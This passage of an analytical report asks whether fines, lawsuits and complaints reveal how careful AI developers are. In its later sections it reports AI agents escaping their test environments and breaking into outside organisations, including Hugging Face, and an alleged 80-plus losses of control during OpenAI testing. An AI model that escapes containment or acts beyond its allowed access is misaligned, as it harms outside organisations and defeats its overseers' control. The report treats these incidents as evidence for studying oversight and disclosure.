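| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | $17 million (annulled) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | $291 million (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | $1.4 billion |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | None |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | None |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | None |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | None |

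The four developers with penalties have the four highest grades. If penalties and grades were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. An observer who took penalties as a sign of carelessness would have ranked the companies in nearly the reverse order of their grades, with Anthropic as the worst and the three with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, among the best.

All four are American companies with many users or large funds, which makes them obvious targets for American lawyers and European regulators. Google and Meta have also been collecting personal data for two decades. This record therefore doesn't show that firms are penalised for being careful. The sums have no clear relation to the firms' grades. Anthropic and Meta, for example, agreed to pay almost the same amount, but their grades are a full letter apart.

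The grades are themselves only a proxy for diligence. The institute works mainly from public information, can't verify what companies tell it, and acknowledges that it has trouble telling whether a firm does little or just discloses little. For example, it does not grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely reveal it. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, which is itself one of the 37 indicators. The four that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also ranked lowest. A careful but secretive developer would therefore do badly, and some of the gap between Anthropic and the failing companies may be due to differences in openness.

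The two measures overlap a little, since one of the index's indicators covers publicly reported incidents and how the company responded to them. But they rank the companies so differently that at least one must be a poor guide to care. The index's content is more relevant, because its experts looked at evidence about testing and monitoring, while the penalties concern books, faces and voices. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits the staffing reports that Vergnolle cites, although both may rely on the same press coverage.

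A company with "None" in the last column may still have faced regulatory action. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes several interventions that ended without a fine. Italy banned DeepSeek's service because the company failed to engage with data protection rules. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Ireland also persuaded Meta to pause its own training plans for nearly a year. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, used supervision to get ten developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to make changes or promise them. If ten of the largest developers all had something to fix, a data protection fine does little to distinguish careless developers from the rest.

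### What determines the size of a fine

Even among penalties for similar failings, the amount depends heavily on factors other than how careful the developer was. One is revenue, which sets the maximum fine under other laws much as it does under the EU's AI Act. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the act's stricter duties will apply to ChatGPT from the end of December because more than 45 million people in the EU use it each month. The fines OpenAI could face will then rise even if its conduct stays the same.

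The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, a penalty that was later annulled, and Character.AI €158,000 in 2026. Both decisions concerned transparency and the protection of minors, among other things. OpenAI's fine was about 95 times as large, but it would be hard to argue that the difference in carelessness was as great.

In class actions, the size of the payment depends even more on the number of people or works involved. The Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. At the same rate, a company that had downloaded a tenth as many books from the same sites, with the same disregard for the copyright owners, would have paid about $145 million.

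The rate per book was the result of bargaining over what a trial might have cost. US copyright law lets owners claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proving any loss, and the highest awards require wilful infringement. A jury would therefore have had some reason to consider Anthropic's state of mind. But the company settled before the trial, which could have left it owing hundreds of billions of dollars. When some authors objected that the settlement was too small, the judge answered that they had not realistically weighed the risks and rewards of going to trial. An outsider can't infer from such a settlement how blameworthy either side thought Anthropic was.

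Regulators, too, can set a fine without properly establishing fault. In 2021, Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million, one of the largest privacy fines in Europe, for targeting advertisements without proper consent. The fine stood for more than four years before a Luxembourg court annulled it in March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the judges largely upheld the violations but found that the authority had not properly assessed how far Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The annulment doesn't show that Amazon took care. The authority can now reconsider the case, and it might well find the company negligent.

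The amount of a fine can mean little if the company doesn't pay it. Authorities in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of $105 million for scraping billions of facial images from the internet. Surfshark reports that Clearview has paid none of the four fines, arguing that it has no physical presence in Europe and so falls outside European jurisdiction. A UK tribunal rejected the company's jurisdictional argument in October 2025. Clearview may sincerely believe the argument, but its refusal to pay is still better evidence about the company than the total fined. Safety diligence includes responding to problems, and several regulators independently identified one that Clearview did not accept their authority to act on.

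### Whether disregard for one law carries over

A defender of the penalty record could reply that the subject of a fine hardly matters. Downloading pirated books and skipping safety tests both save money and time, and often the same executives make both decisions, under the same pressure to release a model before their competitors. A company that disregards copyright or privacy law might therefore be more likely to neglect safety, so a penalty for pirating books would be indirect evidence about its safety testing.

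Some of what outsiders know about xAI fits this argument. Apart from the Grok images and the failing grade, the company faces a lawsuit over air pollution. *xai*, a collection of highly critical Techdirt posts by Bode and Masnick, describes a claim by civil rights and environmental groups that xAI ran gas turbines for a data centre without the necessary permits. The groups sued over 27 turbines, and the number has since grown to 57. The US Justice Department has sided with the company and wants the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds. No court has established the violations. xAI is also a poor test of a general rule, because people picked it as an example for its known troubles in several areas.

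Anthropic is the obvious counterexample to the theory that penalised developers are less careful about safety. It agreed to the largest penalty in Surfshark's count, yet it has the highest overall grade in the index and leads in five of the six areas. Google ranks third despite a long record of penalties under other laws, including an €890 million fine in July 2026 for favouring its own services in search results. Meta fits the theory better. Ireland fined it €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and its grade is a D+. But the companies ranked below Meta have no penalties in Surfshark's count.

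This is weak evidence in either direction. Nine companies are too few, and the larger ones have had more chances to break the law and more regulators watching them. A proper test would compare many firms of similar size, adjusting for how often each is inspected, to see whether those that break data protection law also break safety rules more often. Nobody can run that test on leading AI developers yet, because there have been hardly any penalties for poor testing or security.

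Even if disregard for data law were strongly linked to carelessness about safety, a data-law penalty would be weaker evidence of the carelessness than of the disregard. Evidence about everyday harms is likewise weaker when applied to catastrophes. For example, 80% of the companies that disregard data law might also be careless about safety, compared with 20% of the rest. A penalty that raised the probability that a company disregards data law from 50% to 75% would then raise the probability that it is careless about safety only from 50% to 65%.

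How far a company's disregard for a rule carries over to its safety work probably depends on why it broke the rule. Some violations are legal risks taken where the law is unsettled. Anthropic's lawyers argued that training on copyrighted books was legal, and they won on that point. A company can knowingly take that kind of risk and still test its models thoroughly, although keeping millions of pirated copies is harder to excuse as a close legal question. Other violations are failures to do work that safety also requires, such as assessing a product's risks before launch, checking users' ages or reporting a breach. If the European Commission finds that X broke the law by leaving Grok out of its risk assessments, the finding will be direct evidence of whether the company looks for harm, whatever the size of the fine.

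## What lawsuits and complaints show about care

Lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly harmed people are more relevant to safety than copyright or privacy cases, because the plaintiffs ask how the developer tested its product, what it knew about the dangers and why it released the product anyway. So far, nearly everything the public has learned from these suits is an allegation, and no judge or jury has decided whether the developer was careful in any of the cases described below.

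### Allegations, documents, settlements and findings

An allegation is easy to make. American plaintiffs may plead facts "on information and belief", meaning they believe them but don't know them first-hand. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the state claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a suit like this, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the suit survives, the court has still not checked whether those facts are true.

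How much an allegation counts as evidence depends partly on its source. Florida's account of OpenAI's internal conduct relies heavily on one *New Yorker* article from April 2026. It also draws on other press reports, podcasts, former employees' posts and testimony from other cases. Seeing the article's claims repeated in a complaint should barely change the mind of someone who has already read it.

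Internal documents are much better evidence. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath, plaintiffs may obtain emails and test results that staff wrote before the harm occurred. These can show who knew about a danger and what they did about it, although firms that expect lawsuits may discourage staff from writing problems down. The opposing lawyers choose which passages to quote, and the public may see none of them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers. The order helps her case but gives outsiders no information.

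A lawsuit about another subject can also produce useful evidence. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-making company went to trial in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* notes that Florida now uses two pieces of evidence from that trial: the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". The testimony bears on whether OpenAI's board could oversee safety in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about how engineers test models today.

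When a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the only new evidence is the settlement's terms, if they are public, and any change in conduct that comes with it. A finding at trial is stronger evidence because both sides could challenge the facts presented, but it covers only what the law required the plaintiff to prove. For example, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of state law, with a maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million in total. The state later won an order for another $567 million to repair a public nuisance. No chatbot developer appears to have faced a comparable verdict yet.

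### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become obsessed with a chatbot based on a television character. Garcia alleged that the company's founders had left Google because Google considered this kind of product too risky to release, and had then launched one without adequate protection for children. The company argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design.

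The case might have become the first full examination of a chatbot company's safety work, but in January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. The settlement did not resolve whether the founders had ignored warnings. Outsiders learned more from the company's decision in late 2025, while the suit was pending, to stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. That decision shows that the company could respond to a danger and had the means to impose such a limit, but not whether it should have done so sooner.

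The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged hundreds of their son's messages about self-harm and that nobody had stepped in. If the allegations are true, OpenAI was not diligent in either testing or monitoring.

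OpenAI denied causing the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company said the teenager had broken its terms of service, that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back to age 11, and that the family had quoted his chats selectively. The full logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check whether the quotes were selective. None of these answers addresses how long OpenAI tested the model. A defendant with poor testing can still win on causation, and its record would then look clean.

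MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve such suits, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases that the lawyers described in their motion. Five involved deaths, and in four the plaintiffs based a negligence claim on the breach of a statute, which could let them win without much inquiry into how OpenAI worked. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared in November, the families still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

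Other rulings have been about procedure. A man killed his mother and then himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A database of lawsuits would now have three entries covering these deaths, because Florida also describes them in its complaint.

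Some suits may end before anyone examines OpenAI's precautions. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge agrees with OpenAI on either point, the judge will be ruling on the law, not on whether the company looked for dangerous conversations.

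Outsiders can check a few allegations without discovery. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's schedule for coming off her medication, base part of their case on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Anyone can confirm this difference by reading the rules, but they could learn why OpenAI ranked the two this way only from its staff or internal papers. OpenAI has pointed out that Wan used a model it has since withdrawn.

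### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the suit. Florida alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI, but delivered 1–2%, mostly on its oldest hardware. It repeats the claim that GPT-4o got a one-week evaluation, and alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that in December 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. These specific claims about internal process are more useful than Florida's general charge of recklessness because internal records could settle each of them.

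Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes OpenAI as saying publicly that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" (the university shooting) and that the company works continuously to strengthen its safeguards. In court, OpenAI first argued about where the case belonged. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the company moved the suit to federal court in July and that a federal judge sent it back in September, a ruling on jurisdiction three months into the litigation.

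On 28 September Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida cited the company's own warnings and disclosures as grounds for the request. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

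Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) names the same eight, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still gave that number on 4 December. Including Florida brings the total to nine. Each of the eight states filed a separate suit in its own court, but the allegations largely overlap.

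The eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and marketed it as safe while it reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. Their allegation concerns design choices and gives less detail about testing than Florida's. The states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). OpenAI, which had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No ruling on the merits of the states' claims has been reported.

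California followed on 16 November with a suit over the July attack on Hugging Face, which bears more directly on safety diligence than any of the other cases. State officials had said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, and California sued under its older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

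California also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission made to an investigator is stronger evidence than a claim based on press reports, even when the opposing side relays it. Still, the figure is hard to interpret because the total number of test runs is not public, and the cases could range from a trivial breach of instructions to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details and answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted letters.

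Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds to the suit by saying that every major lab has the same problem, that it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, and that it has engaged constructively with the state. The two accounts of its cooperation can't both be complete. A judge may eventually have to decide which documents OpenAI must produce, and outsiders could learn more from that order than from the final judgment.

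### Whether claims track negligence

Nobody has yet compared a sample of AI lawsuits with an independent assessment of the developers' care. Medical researchers have made this comparison for doctors and hospitals by asking physicians to judge the care from patients' files.

*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) used a random sample of about 31,000 patients who were in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records to decide which patients had been injured through negligence, and the researchers matched the patients to a statewide file of malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim, or about 1.5% when weighted to represent the whole state. There were 47 claims among the 30,195 records located in the main survey, so most of them, roughly 39, did not involve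 negligence as the reviewers defined it.

On the raw counts, 2.9% of negligently injured patients claimed, compared with 0.13% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 22. A claim was still a poor guide to negligence because fewer than 1 patient in 100 had a negligent injury, and from that starting point a ratio of 22 raises the probability of negligence only to about 17%. With AI developers, the observer may start from a much higher suspicion, and the same ratio would then lead to a much higher probability. The absence of a claim was almost worthless as evidence of good care, since 272 of the 280 negligent injuries led to no claim, and this finding applies more directly to AI.

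*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) found much the same. 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue, and reviewers detected no negligence in 14 of the 18 claims in the sample. But reviewers also make mistakes. In the New York study, their agreement on negligence, corrected for chance, was only 0.24 out of 1. Such errors would make claims look less accurate than they are.

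*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) started from the claims instead of the patients. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged whether a medical error had caused an injury. They found no verifiable injury in 3% of the claims and no error in another 37%. Insurers paid on 73% of the claims that involved an injury from error (653 of 889) and on 28% of those that involved an injury without error (145 of 515).

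Payment was therefore 2.6 times as likely when there had been an error. Among claims with an injury, 63% involved an error, compared with 82% of those that were paid and 39% of those that were not. So settlements and verdicts sorted good claims from bad, but with many mistakes. Payments were also larger when there had been an error, averaging about $522,000, compared with $313,000 for claims without one.

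Most claims in New York involved no negligence, while most in the later study involved an error. But "error" is a broader category than "negligence", and the later reviewers had the insurers' files as well as the medical records. The medical studies therefore don't provide a single figure for the share of AI lawsuits that are baseless. Victims of AI may also be less able to sue than patients, who know which hospital treated them. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may never learn which model wrote the code. However, chat logs preserve exactly what a chatbot told its user, so a court can reconstruct a harmful conversation better than an operation.

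Repeated claims are more informative. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) analysed 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 US doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims. Among doctors with any paid claim, 16% had at least two. A rough calculation from the study's totals suggests that share would have been only about 4% if every doctor had faced the same risk.

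The risk of another claim rose with each paid claim. A doctor with three was about three times as likely to have another as a doctor with one, after adjustment for specialty and other characteristics, and had a 24% chance of another within two years. The researchers didn't know how many patients each doctor treated, and a busy doctor who takes on hard cases could collect claims without being careless. But whatever the reason, past claims predicted further ones, and a hospital would be foolish to ignore them when deciding whom to supervise.

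Dozens of suits against OpenAI are comparable to many claims against a doctor only if the suits concern separate failures. Florida links five of the best-known cases, including Raine's, to GPT-4o, and the Wan case concerns the same model. If the allegations are right, one rushed release and one overly agreeable design could explain most of them. The number of suits also has to be weighed against the hundreds of millions of people who used the product. The Hugging Face attack involved different models in a different setting and resulted from a failure of containment, so it adds more to the case against OpenAI than another GPT-4o suit would.

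### Which disputes reach a judgment

Judgments could in principle correct for weak allegations, but the cases that get that far are unusual. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why with a model of bargaining. Suppose a win at trial is worth *J*. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is *Pₚ* and expects to spend *Cₚ* on a trial. The defendant puts the same chance at *P_d* and expects to spend *C_d*. The least the plaintiff will accept is *PₚJ − Cₚ*, and the most the defendant will pay is *P_dJ + C_d*. Leaving aside the cost of settling, they go to trial only if the first amount is larger than the second, which means

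Pₚ − P_d > (Cₚ + C_d) / J

If $10 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $1 million, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's estimate. A gap that large is unlikely in a clear case. If a developer's emails plainly show that it ignored a warning, both sides might put the plaintiff's chance near 90%, and they settle. If the chatbot obviously had nothing to do with the injury, both might put it near 5%, and the plaintiff drops the claim or takes a small sum. Large disagreements arise mostly when the evidence is close to the legal standard.

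The cases that go to trial are then mostly borderline. When both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whether most defendants in the underlying disputes were careful or careless. An observer would therefore learn very little about a developer's other disputes from its record at trial. An individual finding is still evidence about the conduct it covers, as it would be if a jury decided that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o were inadequate.

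Critics have challenged the model's assumptions. The two sides rarely have equal stakes, for example. OpenAI faces dozens of similar suits and is preparing to list its shares, so a single loss could cost it far more than the plaintiff would gain. It therefore has reason to settle any case it might lose and try only those it expects to win, and its verdicts would then overstate its care. Public plaintiffs also bargain over more than money. Florida and New Mexico both rejected an $18 billion child-safety settlement with Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

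The developer also knows how it tested its model, and the plaintiff mostly doesn't. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that the 50% prediction fails when one side has private information like this, and that plaintiffs could win almost any share of trials. A firm that knows it was careful may refuse a settlement demand that a careless firm would pay. In that case, careful defendants are over-represented at trial, and a settlement is mild evidence of carelessness.

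The malpractice data fit this account better than they fit the 50% rule. In the 2006 study, only 15% of claims went to a verdict, and plaintiffs won 21% of those verdicts, while 61% of the claims resolved out of court ended in a payment. Someone who looked only at verdicts would have concluded that nearly four-fifths of the claims had failed. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues that trial outcomes can still be informative, because under many models of settlement a change in the law or in the cases brought shifts the share that plaintiffs win. That helps a researcher with thousands of verdicts, but it doesn't help much with AI developers, who have hardly any.

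### Consumer complaints

A complaint to a regulator or company takes a few minutes, needs no lawyer and usually leads to no ruling, so it deserves less weight than a lawsuit. Complaint counts rise with the number of users, publicity and ease of filing. When California sued OpenAI, the Attorney General's office invited anyone with relevant information to get in touch. If reports about OpenAI now increase, the invitation will have caused some of the increase.

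Dividing the number of complaints by the amount of use removes one of these distortions, as it does for incidents. US insurance regulators publish an index that divides an insurer's share of all complaints by its share of premiums, so 1 is average. Publicity can still distort a rate, because a company in the news attracts more complaints per user.

In medicine, complaints adjusted for activity have predicted later problems. *Patient Complaints and Malpractice Risk* (Hickson, Federspiel and colleagues, 2002) studied 645 doctors in a large American medical group over about six years. Doctors who attracted more unsolicited complaints were more likely to be sued, even after adjusting for how much clinical work they did. This might show only that annoyed patients both complain and sue. Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017) looked instead at surgical complications among 32,125 patients of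 817 surgeons. Patients of surgeons in the quarter with the most earlier complaints had about 14% more complications than patients of surgeons in the quarter with the fewest.

*Nursing Home Consumer Complaints and Quality of Care* (Stevenson, 2006) similarly found that American nursing homes with more complaints tended to do worse in inspections. Inspectors sometimes visit because of a complaint, so the two measures are not fully independent.

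In all these settings, the people complaining could observe at least part of what went wrong, and the researchers compared providers doing broadly similar work. Chatbot users can also observe part of the problem when a model gives them dangerous advice, so complaints per million conversations might be evidence about a developer's safeguards, if developers published the number of conversations. But users can't see a badly isolated test environment or an unread monitoring alert. Other companies' security staff are the outsiders best placed to notice those failures, as at Hugging Face, and one report from them can be better evidence than thousands from the public.

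## Why firms that look harder can have longer records

Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack on their systems, but the victims of several other breaches by AI models in 2026 did not. The public knows about those other breaches mainly because one developer went looking for them. If careful firms look harder, they may have longer records than careless firms with the same failures.

### The argument

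The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure can enter a firm's record only if somebody detects it.
2. Careful firms detect a larger share of their own failures than careless firms do.
3. Careful firms are at least as likely as careless ones to let the failures they detect become public.
4. Therefore, if two firms fail equally often, the more careful one will tend to have the longer record.

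Apart from baseless complaints, a firm's record probably grows only when someone detects a failure. Careful firms detect more of their failures almost by definition, since safety diligence includes looking for them. But this matters little when people outside the firm can easily see the failure themselves. If a family finds a chatbot's dangerous advice on a dead relative's phone, the developer's own monitoring adds little to the chance of a lawsuit.

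The premise about publicity is the weakest. A firm can search thoroughly, fix what it finds and tell nobody, and its lawyers may well advise it to keep quiet. Its record will then look like that of a firm that never searched. Some regulators offer protection to firms that report their own problems, partly to discourage this silence.

The conclusion also applies only to firms that fail equally often, and careful firms presumably fail less.

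### When prevention outweighs detection

Suppose outsiders discover a share *s* of a firm's failures without its help. The firm finds a share *q* of the rest, and it makes public a share *r* of what it finds. Then

share of failures that become public = s + (1 − s) × q × r

The break-even factor is the careful firm's share divided by the careless firm's. The careless firm must fail that many times as often as the careful firm for their records to be equally long. The table shows the factor for a careful firm that finds 70% of the failures outsiders miss and a careless firm that finds 10%.

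| Outsiders find | What the firms publish | Public share, careful firm | Public share, careless firm | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both publish everything they find | 71.5% | 14.5% | 4.9 |
| 5% | Both publish a tenth of it | 11.7% | 6.0% | 2.0 |
| 5% | Only the careful firm publishes | 71.5% | 5% | 14.3 |
| 80% | Both publish everything they find | 94% | 82% | 1.15 |

If outsiders find 80% of failures regardless of how hard the firms look, a careless firm that fails 20% more often than a careful one will have the longer record. If outsiders find only 5% and both firms disclose what they find themselves, the careless firm would have to fail about five times as often. If the careless firm doesn't disclose what it finds, it would have to fail 14 times as often.

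A record of harms that users can see, such as dangerous advice, is therefore better evidence of how careful a developer is than a record of hidden failures, such as escapes from a test environment. A developer that looks careful from its record of visible harms could look careless from its record of hidden failures.

Searching can also lower a firm's count in later years. A firm might have four failures a year for five years without looking for any of them. If it then reviews its logs, finds half of the 20 failures and publishes them, it will have ten records in one year. If what it learns halves its failure rate and it still finds half of its failures, it will have about one record the next year. Anyone who judged the firm in the year of the review would see its highest count just as its safety work was improving.

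### One testing problem at four developers

AI developers hire Irregular, a small Israeli company, to test how well their models can hack. In its exercises, a model has to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the test environment connected. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then broke into the systems of real organisations.

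According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching the transcripts of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day it began searching and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

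Irregular informed the other developers. It told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website, and OpenAI disclosed the breach on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and disclosed it a day later. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that Irregular credited Anthropic with raising the issue first.

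Google heard from Irregular in late July too, but said nothing publicly until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked questions. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said it hadn't disclosed this because the model had stopped and done no harm, according to Moon (2026) in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google did tell the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

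| Developer | How it learned of the breaches | Public disclosure | Incidents disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | 3, later 4 |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | 1 |
| Meta | Irregular told it | 5 August | 1 |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after press questions | 3 |

For seven weeks, Anthropic had three of these breaches on its public record and Google had none, although each company's models had broken into three organisations during the same vendor's tests. Anyone who compared the two firms in August could easily have mistaken a difference in openness for a difference in safety. They couldn't have learned of Google's breaches from the vendor, Irregular, which declined to answer when Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on 7 August whether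 the problem had affected other clients.

Judging by the dates, Anthropic's search also seems to have added to other companies' records. Without it, Irregular might not have found the faulty connection for months, and Meta and Google might still have had nothing to disclose. A firm's record can depend on how hard its competitors look for problems, as well as on its own care.

It is unclear how many failures these were. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers the breaches at all four developers a single issue, but by the developers' own counts there were nine incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes computer scientist Alan Woodward's objection that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular's postmortem gave no total, using phrases like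 "a handful" instead.

Woodward is right about the harm, since each organisation suffered its own breach, but Irregular's way of counting is better for comparing the developers. A fault at a shared supplier is weak evidence of which client was most careless. It still reflects poorly on all four clients, because none of them appears to have caught the problem before late July. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose it sooner.

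The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, handled a similar failure differently. During one of its tests in July, models acted against real people and services outside the exercise. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute then reported 19 events, two of them involving an OpenAI model, and named the models. A reader who only counted incidents would think AISI's tests were far more dangerous than Irregular's, because only AISI gave a number.

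### The Hugging Face breach is different

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models doesn't fit this pattern of careful firms revealing more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, whereas in the tests at Irregular the route to the internet was already open.

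Hugging Face, the victim, reported an intrusion that it suspected was carried out by an autonomous AI agent about a week before OpenAI identified its models as the source. The incident would have entered the record even if OpenAI had never searched for anything, so the company can't explain it as a result of looking hard.

OpenAI's later entries are more mixed. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes unexpected visits by OpenAI's agents to US government websites, which the company found in a review it began after the July attack. It also lists attempted hacks that Transluce, an independent research lab, detected and attributed to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. Both kinds of entry are evidence of a failure, but only those from a firm's own review also show that the firm was looking for problems. An outsider's finding may mean that the firm missed the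 failure.

### How the count followed the search

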